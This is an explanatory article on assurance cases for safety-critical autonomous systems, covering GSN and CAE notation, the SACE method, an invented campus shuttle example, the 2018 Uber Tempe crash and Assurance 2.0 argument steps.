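# Assurance cases for safety-critical autonomous systems: building them, judging them, and where false confidence comes from

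## What an assurance case is

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a defined setting. When the property is safety, regulators usually call it a safety case. Companies that run nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, and developers of driverless cars and other autonomous machines now write them too. Readers usually use an assurance case to make a decision, such as whether to license a reactor or let a car drive itself on public roads.

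### Claim, argument and evidence

*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) divides an assurance case into three parts. The claim states the property to be assured. The evidence records facts about the system's design, construction and testing. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to establish the claim.

Suppose a man hangs a rope swing from an oak and tells his neighbour that it is safe. She asks for whom, and he narrows the claim to one child at a time, under 40 kg, in dry weather. That is now his top claim, the statement the whole case must establish. His evidence is the label on the rope, which gives a safe load of 200 kg, the word of a tree surgeon who looked at the branch in March, and his own test of sitting on the swing. His argument, which he would normally leave unsaid, is that the swing fails only if the rope, the branch or the knot fails,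 and that his evidence rules out all three. He relies on the label for the rope, the tree surgeon's word for the branch, and the fact that the swing held his weight for the knot.

Now that he has stated his argument, she can find its flaws without any new evidence. The label describes new rope, but this rope has hung outdoors for two winters. He sat still, but a swinging child jerks the knot. His list of failures was also incomplete, because a child can hit the trunk even if the rope, branch and knot all hold.

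Each inference of this kind is an argument step, which runs from evidence or smaller claims (subclaims) to the claim they support. In an engineered system, each step's claim helps support the next, up to the top claim. Rushby stresses that the resulting argument is inductive, meaning that good support makes the top claim very likely but doesn't prove it. Some doubt always remains because nobody can test every path through software of even moderate size.

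### What the argument adds to a standard

The older way to assure a system is to follow a standard. Developers of software for commercial airliners work to DO-178C, a set of guidelines with 71 objectives for the most critical software. Such a document lists the evidence a developer must produce, but does not give the committee's reasons for thinking that this evidence shows the system is safe.

Rushby tried to recover those reasons for one part of DO-178C, on reviewing a program's high-level requirements. Some of the objectives clearly work together to ensure that the software requirements correctly include everything the aircraft system needs and nothing else. Five others had no stated purpose. Rushby interprets one of these, that the requirements be verifiable, as a way to raise trust in the main checks. This interpretation is sensible, but it is a reconstruction, so a developer who wants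 to replace the objective with a newer technique still has no stated reasoning to address. The previous version of the guidelines allowed alternative methods if the developer supplied a rationale, which was hard to do when the guidelines gave none for their own methods.

A strong argument for standards is their record. In 2015, Rushby knew of no serious airliner incident traced to faulty software rather than to faulty requirements for it. A whole industry also scrutinizes a standard for years, whereas a case written for one system may have no readers outside the developer and the regulator. Rushby therefore proposes building most cases from templates that the wider community has already examined. The argument for writing the reasoning down is strongest for systems like driverless vehicles, which are so unlike their predecessors that we can learn little from the earlier systems' record.

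### From British factories to autonomous machines

Rushby traces the modern safety case to Britain. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens proposed that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. Parliament passed a law based on these proposals in 1974. That same year, an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and the new Health and Safety Executive drafted rules requiring operators to justify the safety of hazardous sites. Before those rules took effect, a plant at Seveso, Italy, released a large quantity of dioxin, and the European Community based a directive on the British draft.

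Offshore oil stayed under an older permit system until 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases, and the industry adopted them. Within a decade, reportable offshore accidents in Britain had fallen by more than 75%, but this before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from everything else that changed after Piper Alpha.

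The practice of making the argument explicit came from the nuclear industry. British nuclear engineers had written safety cases since the 1950s, as narratives about a plant's design. In the late 1970s they considered an American reactor whose emergency shutdown relied on computers, and found no good way to fit computers into the narrative, so they required an argument linking the evidence to the safety goals. These arguments were still written in prose and hard to pick out. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, who studied industrial safety cases, wrote in 1995 that they always had to annotate and cross-reference a case to extract its argument.

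The defence, rail and medical device industries also adopted the method. Most people now quote the definition from a British defence standard, a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, reuses that wording and makes the safety case central, as do the UN rules described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

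### How to read a GSN diagram

Two notations were developed to make arguments visible. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional body, now maintains it. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the elements below. The examples come from an SCSC teaching diagram about an industrial control system.

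| Element | Appearance | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The control system is acceptably safe to operate |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the goals below support the goal above | Argue over each identified hazard |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Fault tree analysis |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Information that fixes the scope or meaning of a claim | The system's operating role |
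| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported | All hazards have been identified |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for using a claim or strategy | The allocation of integrity levels is correct and complete |
| Undeveloped mark | Hollow diamond under a goal or strategy | A sign that this line of argument stops here for now | (none in this diagram) |
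| "Supported by" | Line with solid arrowhead | Runs from a claim down to its support | From the top goal to the goals beneath it |
| "In context of" | Line with hollow arrowhead | Runs to a context, assumption or justification | From the top goal to the operating role |

The top claim, that the control system is acceptably safe, rests on two goals. The first goal is that the developers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all identified hazards. A strategy splits this into a goal for each hazard: the first hazard has been eliminated, the second has a probability below one in a million per year, and the third below one in a thousand per year. The circles at the bottom refer to formal verification (mathematical proof about the software) and a fault tree, which works back from a failure to the faults that could combine to cause it. The second goal concerns safety integrity levels, which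 grade how rigorous the development of a protective function must be. The primary protection system has level 4 and the secondary has level 2, with records of the development process as evidence.

An author who places goals under another goal is asserting that the upper goal is true if all the lower ones are. Using GSN does not establish that the argument is true, as SCSC states plainly. The ovals are worth checking first. Everything about hazards depends on the assumption that the hazard list is complete, which is the assumption that failed in the rope swing example. The oval marked J is also odd, because "correct and complete" is a further claim, with no reason given to believe it. SCSC remarks that a reader could fairly ask whether anyone had shown those levels to be appropriate.

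A context or an assumption attached to a goal applies to all the argument beneath that goal, but a justification applies only to the element it is attached to. The arrows may not form a loop, because a goal would then support itself.

Rushby objects that GSN lets authors omit the strategy between a goal and its subgoals, so different readers may silently supply different reasoning. He also objects that people disagree about what a context box means. The teaching diagram has one labelled "Control System Definition". Some would take it as a claim that the system in operation matches its definition, others as background or as an explanation of a term. If the author meant it as an explanation and the regulator reads it as a claim, the regulator will believe that someone has checked the match.

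### How CAE differs

Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) comes from Adelard, a British safety consultancy. Its diagrams hold much the same content as GSN diagrams, but the arrows run upward from support to claim and rectangles hold evidence, so readers used to GSN can easily misread them. The larger difference is in emphasis, since GSN users tend to rely on the diagram's structure to convey the argument, while CAE gives each argument step its own node, where the author can explain at length why the step works.

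That explanation matters because plausible steps can be wrong. In Rushby's example, showing that an aeroplane's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe does not show that the aeroplane is safe, because the danger may lie in how the parts act together. CAE therefore provides a place to state the condition under which a step holds. Rushby says CAE requires an argument node between claims, but Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* calls the node optional, though often good practice, so a CAE diagram can have the same gaps as a GSN one. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes a newer form called Assurance 2.0 that adds nodes for defeaters, which are recorded reasons why a claim, a step or an item of evidence might be wrong.

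### Why autonomy makes the case harder

Assurance cases for autonomous machines use three more terms. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to harm in some circumstances. For example, a car that has lost track of a pedestrian is in a hazardous state whether or not it hits anyone. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather and times of day, in which the designers intend the system to operate. A learned component, such as the software that picks out pedestrians in a camera image, is a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules.

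Official definitions of hazard vary, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) shows by comparing the main automotive standards. ISO 26262 ties hazards to malfunctions, on the implicit assumption that a vehicle will be safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. ISO 21448 adds harm that comes from incomplete requirements or from technical limits such as a sensor's range. The difference matters when a crash involves no broken part. In one such account, a robotaxi followed the front half of a long articulated bus and drove into the back half, which it had detected but disregarded.

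A conventional machine usually has a human operator who can deal with unexpected situations. *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022) links the past success of assurance cases to clearly defined operating contexts and human operators to fall back on. ISO 26262 grades hazards partly by controllability, which is hard to apply to a car with nobody in it. A pilot is supposed to stay out of extreme weather, so the aircraft's safety case can leave that judgement to the pilot. A driverless car must itself recognise the edge of its operational design domain, and must do something acceptable when a sudden change puts it outside. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) therefore split their model argument just below the top claim into one branch for operation inside the defined context and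 another for operation outside it.

Stopping is the obvious fallback, but it can also cause harm. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. Koopman and Widen note that this often happens when a car immobilises itself to avoid a crash. Nobody has definitively linked any of these incidents to an injury, but delaying a fire engine is a real risk, and a safety argument limited to crashes would omit it.

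The environment is also open, meaning that nobody can list everything in it. A concert once overloaded the mobile phone network and stranded a group of robotaxis on a street that had nothing to do with the concert. Off the road, *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) gives the example of trespassers, whom a human operator can often handle better than a robot can. The assumption that all hazards have been identified is hard to defend for any system, and in an open environment it is nearly indefensible unless the assurance case's author explains how the search for hazards was done and what happens when it has missed one.

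Learned components cause a different difficulty. Much of DO-178C consists of checking software against requirements, but no one can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, which is largely why developers train a component on examples instead. A reviewer then has no full specification to compare the behaviour with, so the argument has to rely on the training data and on tests, which can cover only a sample of possible situations. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, in *The Safety of Autonomy*, hold that existing safety processes still work but need supplementing, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. Hawkins and colleagues agree in practice. They keep the usual structure of a safety argument, and many of their additions are side arguments about whether a key input, such as the list of hazardous scenarios, is good enough to rely on.

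### The system, the argument and the document

People who discuss safety cases easily confuse the system, the argument about it and the document that presents the argument. A system's safety depends on how it behaves, so explaining it better does not make it safer. An argument is sound when its steps hold and its evidence is strong enough to support them. A document is persuasive when it convinces readers of the top claim.

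A safe system, a sound argument and a persuasive document can each exist without the others. Airliners are very safe without an explicit argument for why, and Rushby writes of the practices behind them that "we do not really know why they are effective". Wilson, Kelly and McDermid often found a convincing argument in those industrial cases, but it was hard to see in the documents. Because the reasoning is inductive, a system with a sound argument will occasionally turn out to be dangerous. The official review of the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft warned about the most worrying combination, a persuasive document with a weak argument.

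The standard definitions do not help much. In "compelling, comprehensible and valid", only "valid" describes the argument itself, while the other two adjectives describe its effect on a reader. UL 4600 goes further and defines a safe vehicle as one whose risk is acceptable as defined by the safety case. Koopman and Widen observe that this gives whoever writes the case latitude over what "safe" means.

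Spurious confidence is belief in the top claim that is stronger than the argument and evidence justify. What later happens to the system does not settle whether the confidence was spurious. If the swing holds all summer, a neighbour who trusted it because of the label was still overconfident in June, although by September she has better evidence. An accident does not show that confidence was spurious if the risk was honestly stated in the case and someone had accepted it. A reviewer can therefore look for spurious confidence before the system has hurt anybody, by comparing how strongly the case encourages belief with how strongly its steps and evidence support that belief.

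## Setting the claim, the operating conditions and the hazards at design time

False confidence can enter an assurance case before anyone has tested the system. Engineers decide early what to claim, where the system may operate and which hazards to guard against. Later tests mostly check what those decisions cover, so a hazard that nobody listed will probably go untested and be missing from the case.

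Hawkins and colleagues put these decisions in order in SACE, their method for autonomous systems. The method starts from a concept for a machine and works down to requirements for its subsystems. Engineers usually go through the stages several times, because later work turns up things that earlier work missed.

| Stage | Question for the engineers | What the stage produces |
|---|---|---|
| Operating context | What will the system do by itself, and in what conditions? | A description of its autonomous capabilities, a model of the operating domain, a set of operating scenarios, and reports validating the model and the scenarios |
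| Hazardous scenarios | In which situations could its decisions lead to harm? | An analysis of the decisions, a list of hazardous scenarios and a validation report |
| Safe operating concept | How must the whole system behave? | Safety requirements for the whole system, limits on operation after a failure, and a justification of both |
| Safety requirements | What must each part do? | Requirements for each level of the design, with reasons why they preserve the intent of the level above |
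| Design | Can this design meet the requirements? | The design, a log of decisions, a justification and an independent review |
| Hazardous failures | What new dangers does the design bring? | A safety analysis, and further requirements or design changes |

Two more stages cover operation outside the intended conditions and verification of the system.

The following example and all its figures are invented. A university plans to run a driverless shuttle along a 3 km campus route, from the railway station to the library, at up to 25 km/h. The shuttle has eight seats and no attendant. A supervisor in a control room can stop it and speak to the passengers but cannot steer it.

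### Choosing the top claim

The top claim of the model argument in SACE is that the system is "sufficiently safe" throughout its operational life. Hawkins and colleagues do not define the phrase. Its meaning depends on law, ethics and the risks people will tolerate, so they assume the developer already has an acceptable definition. Three definitions are common.

One possible top-level claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The US National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 was meant to protect the public from "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and Waymo, the robotaxi company, builds its safety case on the same idea. The wording leaves room to consider how bad an injury would be and who would suffer it. But somebody has to decide what counts as unreasonable, and a developer who decides after seeing the test results can make almost any system pass.

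Another claim is that the system is safer than a human driver on average. This is harder to measure than it sounds because people disagree about which human to compare it with. Hawkins and colleagues describe a UK Law Commission public consultation that offered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, and the average driver. None won a majority. An average can also hide a change in who gets hurt, which is one reason some people propose judging a vehicle scenario by scenario instead.

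The third definition, familiar from British health and safety law, is that risk is as low as reasonably practicable. *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* (Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli, 2023) divides this into two conditions. The risk must be within tolerable bounds, and the developer must either take every further measure that is practical and proportionate or justify leaving it out. Keeping an aircraft on the ground, for example, would remove the risk of a crash but would not be practical.

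A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose that human-driven minibuses on the campus route injure eight passengers and two pedestrians per million kilometres, and that the engineers expect the shuttle to injure one passenger and five pedestrians over the same distance. The shuttle is safer on average, with six injuries instead of ten. A regulator could still call its risk unreasonable, because pedestrians never chose to ride in it and it would injure them two and a half times as often as the minibuses do. If an affordable extra sensor would prevent two of the five pedestrian injuries, the shuttle also fails the test of reasonable practicability.

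Suppose the university fits the sensor, no other practicable measure remains, and four injuries per million kilometres is tolerable. The shuttle then passes the tests of reasonable practicability and the human average. Pedestrians are still worse off than they were with the minibuses, with three injuries instead of two, so the dispute about unreasonable risk continues. The human comparison also depends on which drivers are used, because the same shuttle would have failed it if the minibus drivers had been exceptional and injured only three people per million kilometres.

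The university settles on the top claim that, on its route and within its listed operating conditions, the shuttle poses a tolerable risk to passengers and passers-by, and that no reasonably practicable measure would reduce that risk further.

### Describing where the shuttle may run

That claim means little until the engineers have listed the operating conditions. They first state that the shuttle drives, stops and works its doors by itself. Then they define the operational design domain, which Hawkins and colleagues call the operational domain model.

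| Condition | Limits for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Route | A fixed 3 km road with six stops, two marked pedestrian crossings and slopes of up to 1 in 12 |
| Speed | Up to 25 km/h, or 10 km/h across the main square |
| Hours | 07:00 to 22:00, with street lamps working after dark |
| Weather | Rain up to 4 mm per hour, visibility of at least 100 m, air temperature above 3 °C |
| People and traffic | Adults, children, wheelchair users, cyclists, scooter riders, dogs and delivery vans |
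| Passengers | Up to eight, all seated |

Nobody could test the shuttle against a list like "daytime and evening, in normal weather, in areas with people", though it would have been easier to write. Two testers could disagree about whether a downpour is normal, and after a crash the developer could say that the weather had been abnormal. A reader might also take a week of tests in drizzle as evidence about every kind of rain.

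A description of the operating conditions can be too coarse if it lists only "people". In their example of a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, Hawkins and colleagues want children and adults listed separately because the differences between them affect safety. They also want an office robot's domain model to include the material of the walls, since some sensors cannot detect a translucent wall. But too much detail produces more combinations than engineers can analyse. Six conditions with five settings each give 15,625. Hawkins and colleagues offer no formula for the right level of detail, and expect engineers to revise it as they learn which differences matter.

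A limit is useful only if somebody or something can tell when conditions have crossed it, so the shuttle needs a way to measure rain or a supervisor who does it. The list also describes the campus only as it is at design time, and a new building or a rise in electric scooter use can make it wrong after release.

### Finding the hazards

To find hazardous scenarios, the engineers break each journey into steps and identify every point where the shuttle must choose what to do. For each one, they write down the real state of the surroundings, the state registered by the software, and the options. Hawkins and colleagues tabulate an example in which a robot may have an object in its path and can carry on, slow down, steer around the object, or stop and wait. The obvious danger is that the robot carries on at full speed toward an object the software has not registered. They also mark "stop and wait"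 as a possible obstruction, even when the object is real and the software has registered it correctly.

An autonomous system can perceive a situation correctly and still make a dangerous decision. In another example from Hawkins and colleagues, an automatic insulin pump correctly detects that a patient's blood sugar has risen but keeps the dose the same. They therefore define a hazardous scenario by the task, the surroundings and the decision, and treat what the software detected as only a possible cause.

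The university's engineers list five hazards.

| Hazard | State of the shuttle | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected person | Moving towards someone whom the software has not registered | The shuttle hits the person |
| Footpath drift | Driving closer to the footpath than the software calculates | The shuttle hits someone at the kerb |
| Trapped passenger | Pulling away with a coat or bag strap caught in the door | The shuttle drags the passenger |
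| Harsh braking | Braking hard with a passenger out of their seat or a cyclist close behind | The passenger falls, or the cyclist runs into the shuttle |
| Hidden crossing | Standing where it hides a pedestrian crossing from other traffic | A van hits someone who steps out from behind the shuttle |

Engineers who look only for failures and collisions will miss the hidden crossing, because the shuttle is stationary, every part of it works, and it touches nobody. They are more likely to find it if they also consider what Hawkins and colleagues call non-mission interactions, meaning encounters with people and things that have no part in the shuttle's task, such as the van driver.

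A missing hazard does more damage to a case than a badly handled one. A reviewer can object to a weak argument about harsh braking. But if the hidden crossing is missing, the reviewer sees four hazards, each with good evidence, and a claim that the engineers have dealt with all of them. Hawkins and colleagues recommend checking the list through independent review, simulation, and comparison of the listed scenarios with field records. These checks show that the engineers searched well but not that they found every hazard, so the case should include only the first claim.

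### Turning hazards into requirements

The safe operating concept states how the whole shuttle must behave to control each hazard. Hawkins and colleagues want these requirements to describe behaviour that an outsider could observe, so the engineers specify what the shuttle must do before they specify what its brakes must do. For the hazard of an undetected person, the engineers write, "When a person is in its path, the shuttle shall stop before reaching them."

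Next they divide this requirement among the parts of the design. At 25 km/h the shuttle covers about 3.5 m in the half second that its software and brakes need to respond. Braking gently, at 3 m/s², it needs another 8 m to stop. The total is 11.5 m, so the engineers require the sensors to detect a person at 12 m. The supplier shows that the sensors can do this, and the brakes pass a separate test.

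The calculation assumes a level road. On a downhill slope of 1 in 12, gravity reduces the braking deceleration by about 0.8 m/s², and the shuttle needs 14.5 m to stop. If its sensors detect a person at 12 m, it reaches that person while still moving at about 12 km/h. The shuttle fails its overall requirement even though every part meets its own. The listed operating conditions included the slope, but the engineer who did the calculation was picturing a flat test track.

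Hawkins and colleagues warn that some information will always stay implicit in a high-level requirement, partly because engineers later make design decisions that need more detail. They therefore want developers to explain why each set of lower-level requirements preserves the intent of the one above, not just link the two on a diagram. In their example of a car that must keep its distance from the vehicle in front, the explanation includes assumptions about both vehicles' brakes and the friction of the road, and the developer must record and validate each one. A reviewer can learn a lot by asking for these assumptions. If the shuttle's engineers can't list them, the 12 m figure deserves little confidence, however good the sensor tests are.

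A design can also create new hazards. Hawkins and colleagues describe a shuttle that uses cameras to measure its distance from the footpath. Its designers discover that the cameras work badly in strong, low sunlight. The university's engineers find the same problem with footpath drift. Their operating conditions cover rain, visibility and temperature but not the angle of the sun, so they have to add it. The sun would also dazzle a second camera of the same type, so they need a different kind of sensor or a rule against running the shuttle in such light.

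For some failures, the engineers can define a reduced operating domain, a narrower set of conditions that applies only after the failure. If the long-range sensor fails, the shuttle may continue to the next stop at 8 km/h. At that speed it can stop in just over 2 m, even on the slope, so short-range sensors are enough.

### When hazards interact

Engineers tend to work through a hazard list one row at a time, and the argument pattern in SACE similarly makes a separate claim for each hazardous scenario. Each row can then look finished even when the measures taken for one hazard make another worse.

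For example, three measures could solve the shuttle's problem on the slope. Braking at 6 m/s² would stop the shuttle well within 12 m, but it would also throw a passenger who had left their seat. More sensitive sensors could detect people at 15 m, but they would probably raise more false alarms, each causing an unexpected stop that might hide a crossing or surprise a cyclist. A speed limit of 22 km/h on the slope solves the problem without adding to any other hazard. The engineers can see that the speed limit is the best choice only by comparing all three measures against every hazard in the table.

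Hazards can also share a cause. After an evening shower, a wet road can lengthen the stopping distance and, if the sun is low, reflect sunlight into the cameras. An engineer who assesses the two hazards separately and multiplies their small probabilities will greatly underestimate the chance of both occurring, because they tend to occur together.

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, examine why arguments about AI-based systems carry more uncertainty than those about conventional ones, and what would close the gap. They recommend causal models of the environment and the system, which let engineers judge more rigorously whether a set of requirements is complete and consistent. In a causal model of the campus, the shower would have arrows to both the brakes and the cameras, so the engineers could see that the two problems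 have a common cause.

Even with such models, Burton and colleagues expect that some uncertainty will always remain, because both the environment and the system are complex. On the campus, the environment includes everything that several thousand people might do near a road, and the system includes a learned component. Burton and colleagues therefore want developers to keep revisiting the argument and to be open about how strong its claims are. A causal model also contains only the causes somebody thought of, so it is better at exposing interactions between known hazards than at finding unknown ones.

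### The Tempe crash

All these errors are easier to see in a real design. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, a Volvo, while an employee sat at the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives an unusually full account of what the software did.

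Uber's software predicted an object's path partly from its type. It assigned vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and could predict that they would cross only by using their measured movement, provided that it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

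Part of Uber's organisation knew about such pedestrians, but that knowledge did not reach the design. Uber's training prepared the supervising employees for them, and those employees told investigators that they met them routinely. The company's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
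|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

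Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each of which seemed to be standing still or travelling along a lane. The two design choices made each other worse. Giving pedestrians a goal of crossing would not have helped by itself, because the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Keeping the earlier positions might have helped, since they showed her moving sideways towards the car's lane.

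A hazard table that recorded only whether a person was present and whether the software had detected something would have shown nothing wrong here. The later SACE guidance has a better method in its stage on hazardous failures. Engineers apply guidewords to each part of the design to prompt ideas about how it could go wrong. Hawkins and colleagues suggest "other than" for an object classified as something it is not, and "intermittent" for a classification that comes and goes.

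With 1.2 seconds left, the software registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a need for braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. The software then held back from braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to allow time to check the hazard and find another path, or for the employee to take over, but the car didn't alert the employee when it began. After the delay, the software would brake up to its limit only if that would prevent the crash entirely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded the alert and began to slow the car, which hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

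The delay relied on an attentive employee, and two other decisions had made that reliance riskier. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber had a reason for each decision, but together they left as the last safeguard one person, who was streaming a television show on a phone.

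The NTSB found that the probable cause was the employee's failure to monitor the road, and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of these employees among the contributing factors. People are bad at watching automation that seldom fails, so Uber should have treated the employee's inattention as a hazard and planned for it. Ryan Conmy and colleagues compared the findings with a bow-tie analysis, a common method that maps the causes and consequences of a hazard, and found that the analysis would have left out several of the human roles involved.

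The published operating conditions were loose as well. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists all lighting conditions and most weather, except heavy rain and snow, and none of the listed conditions concern how people behave near the road. The software enforced only the route, and the employee was responsible for noticing when the weather had become too bad.

Uber's group appears to have had no safety case at the time. According to NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, it had a technical team for system safety but no formal safety plan and no guiding document for safety. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing, and the federal government only invited them to submit a safety self-assessment. In July 2019, sixteen months after the crash, Uber announced a safety case whose top claim was that its self-driving vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on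 public roads". Quartz described it as the industry's first. Uber could have had an earlier, unpublished one, but nothing in NTSB's findings or the 2019 announcement suggests that it did. The crash is therefore good evidence about errors in design and risk management, but it does not show that a safety case failed.

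## Building the argument from the claim down to the evidence

The university's top claim covers every passenger, every passer-by and every hour of operation, so no single test could support it. The engineers have to divide it into smaller claims, and keep dividing those until each is narrow enough to check against a test, a calculation or a record. Even when all the smaller claims are true, together they may not be enough to establish the larger one.

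### Ways to divide a claim

The engineers can divide the top claim by hazard and argue that they have controlled each of the five hazards on their list. They then also need to claim that they have identified all the hazards and considered them both individually and in combination. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call this extra claim a side-claim in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*.

Dividing the claim by component gives separate claims about the sensors, the software and the brakes. The side-claim is that the whole shuttle has the property if every part has it. This is true of some properties, such as containing no lead, but not of stopping in time. The engineers discovered this when sensors and brakes that each met their requirements could not stop the shuttle on the slope.

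They can also divide by operating condition, and claim that the shuttle stops in time by day, after dark and in rain. The side-claim is that these conditions cover everything the operational design domain allows, including rain after dark. Or they can divide by life-cycle stage, and claim that the design is safe, that the factory built the shuttle to the design, and that maintenance keeps it to the design. The side-claim is then that the stages leave nothing out, but they could easily miss a software update installed the night before opening.

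Most cases mix these methods, and it is usually better to divide by hazard near the top and by component further down. Dividing by component first lets each team or supplier write its own part of the argument, but it leaves no obvious place for a hazard like the hidden crossing, in which every component works.

### Five permitted steps

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, is a stricter form of CAE. Authors may use only five kinds of argument step, and they must explain in writing why each step works.

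| Step | What it does | Example from the shuttle | What the author must also show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Tolerable risk" becomes a limit on injuries per million kilometres | The limit captures what "tolerable" meant |
| Decomposition | Divides a claim over a list | One claim for each hazard | The list is complete |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another | Results from the supplier's other shuttles stand in for this one | The shuttles and their surroundings are alike in the ways that matter |
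| Calculation | Works out one value from others | Stopping distance from speed, delay and braking | The formula fits the real road |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects evidence to a claim about what somebody measured | Test records support a claim about the test results | The records are genuine and complete |

A side-claim has the same logical force as any other claim in its step. If S is the side-claim, A and B are the subclaims and C is the claim above them, then

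S → (A ∧ B → C) is equivalent to (S ∧ A ∧ B) → C.

If S is false, the step gives no support to C, however good the evidence for A and B.

Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, meaning that C must be true if S, A and B are all true. If the subclaims merely suggest C, they argue, either the step is a fallacy or a subclaim is missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives three ways to mark a doubtful step: a warning sign, a defeater, or an unsupported subclaim showing that something may be missing. Before the case is finished, its writers must close the gap or openly accept it as a residual doubt.

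The top claim is still not certain, because the side-claims and evidence are only well supported, but a reviewer can now locate the remaining doubt.

*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024), by contrast, describes safety-case arguments as usually inductive. An author can satisfy the rule that every step be deductive just by adding a side-claim that nothing else matters. The claim that the hazard list is complete is hard to justify. Bloomfield and Rushby would accept evidence that the team diligently used a well-accepted method of hazard analysis, though an honest author would still record a residual doubt. Even so, the rule is useful because it makes the author state the completeness claim, so a reviewer can object to it.

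Evidence normally needs two steps. The lower one supports a claim about "something measured", and the upper one connects this to a claim about "something useful". Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with American bombers and fighters of the Second World War. Bullet holes were counted only on planes that returned from combat, which had 1.73 holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. This seemed to show that the fuselage needed armour more, but the statistician Abraham Wald realised that planes hit badly in the engines had not come back, and advised putting armour where there were no holes. The holes had been counted correctly, but the step from damage to survival was mistaken.

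Software such as Bloomfield and Rushby's tool can check the argument's structure, for example that every line of reasoning ends in evidence or a declared assumption. It cannot check whether a step is true, because the claims are in ordinary language, so a diagram can pass every automatic check and still be wrong throughout.

### One branch of the shuttle's argument

The branch below covers the hazard that the shuttle fails to stop for a pedestrian. Both the shuttle and the figures are invented. Just above this branch, a concretion step has replaced "tolerable risk" from this hazard with a limit of two injuries per million kilometres.

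- C1. Within its operating conditions, the shuttle injures at most two people per million kilometres by failing to stop for someone in its path.
  - Context: The university's list of operating conditions, with no running in low sun and a limit of 22 km/h on every downhill stretch. "In its path" means standing in, or walking across, the strip ahead of the shuttle, at least 12 m away. Other branches cover people who step out closer than that or who walk towards the shuttle.
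  - C2. The shuttle fails to stop in time in at most 10 of every 100,000 encounters with such a person.
    - C3. The software registers the person at 12 m or more in all but 6 of 100,000 encounters.
      - C4. In 50,000 recorded encounters, the software registered every person in time.
        - Evidence: Recordings from the supplier's shuttles on other campuses. Staff marked every person in them without seeing the software's output.
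      - C5 (side-claim). Those encounters are a fair sample of the ones to expect on this route.
        - Evidence: A comparison of people, clothing, light and weather in the recordings and on the route.
        - Assumption: The university's shuttle will keep the same sensors and software version.
    - C6. The shuttle brakes at 3 m/s² within half a second of registering the person, and keeps braking until it stops, in all but 3 of 100,000 encounters.
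      - Evidence: 100,000 bench runs of the software and brakes without a failure, and an analysis of brake faults.
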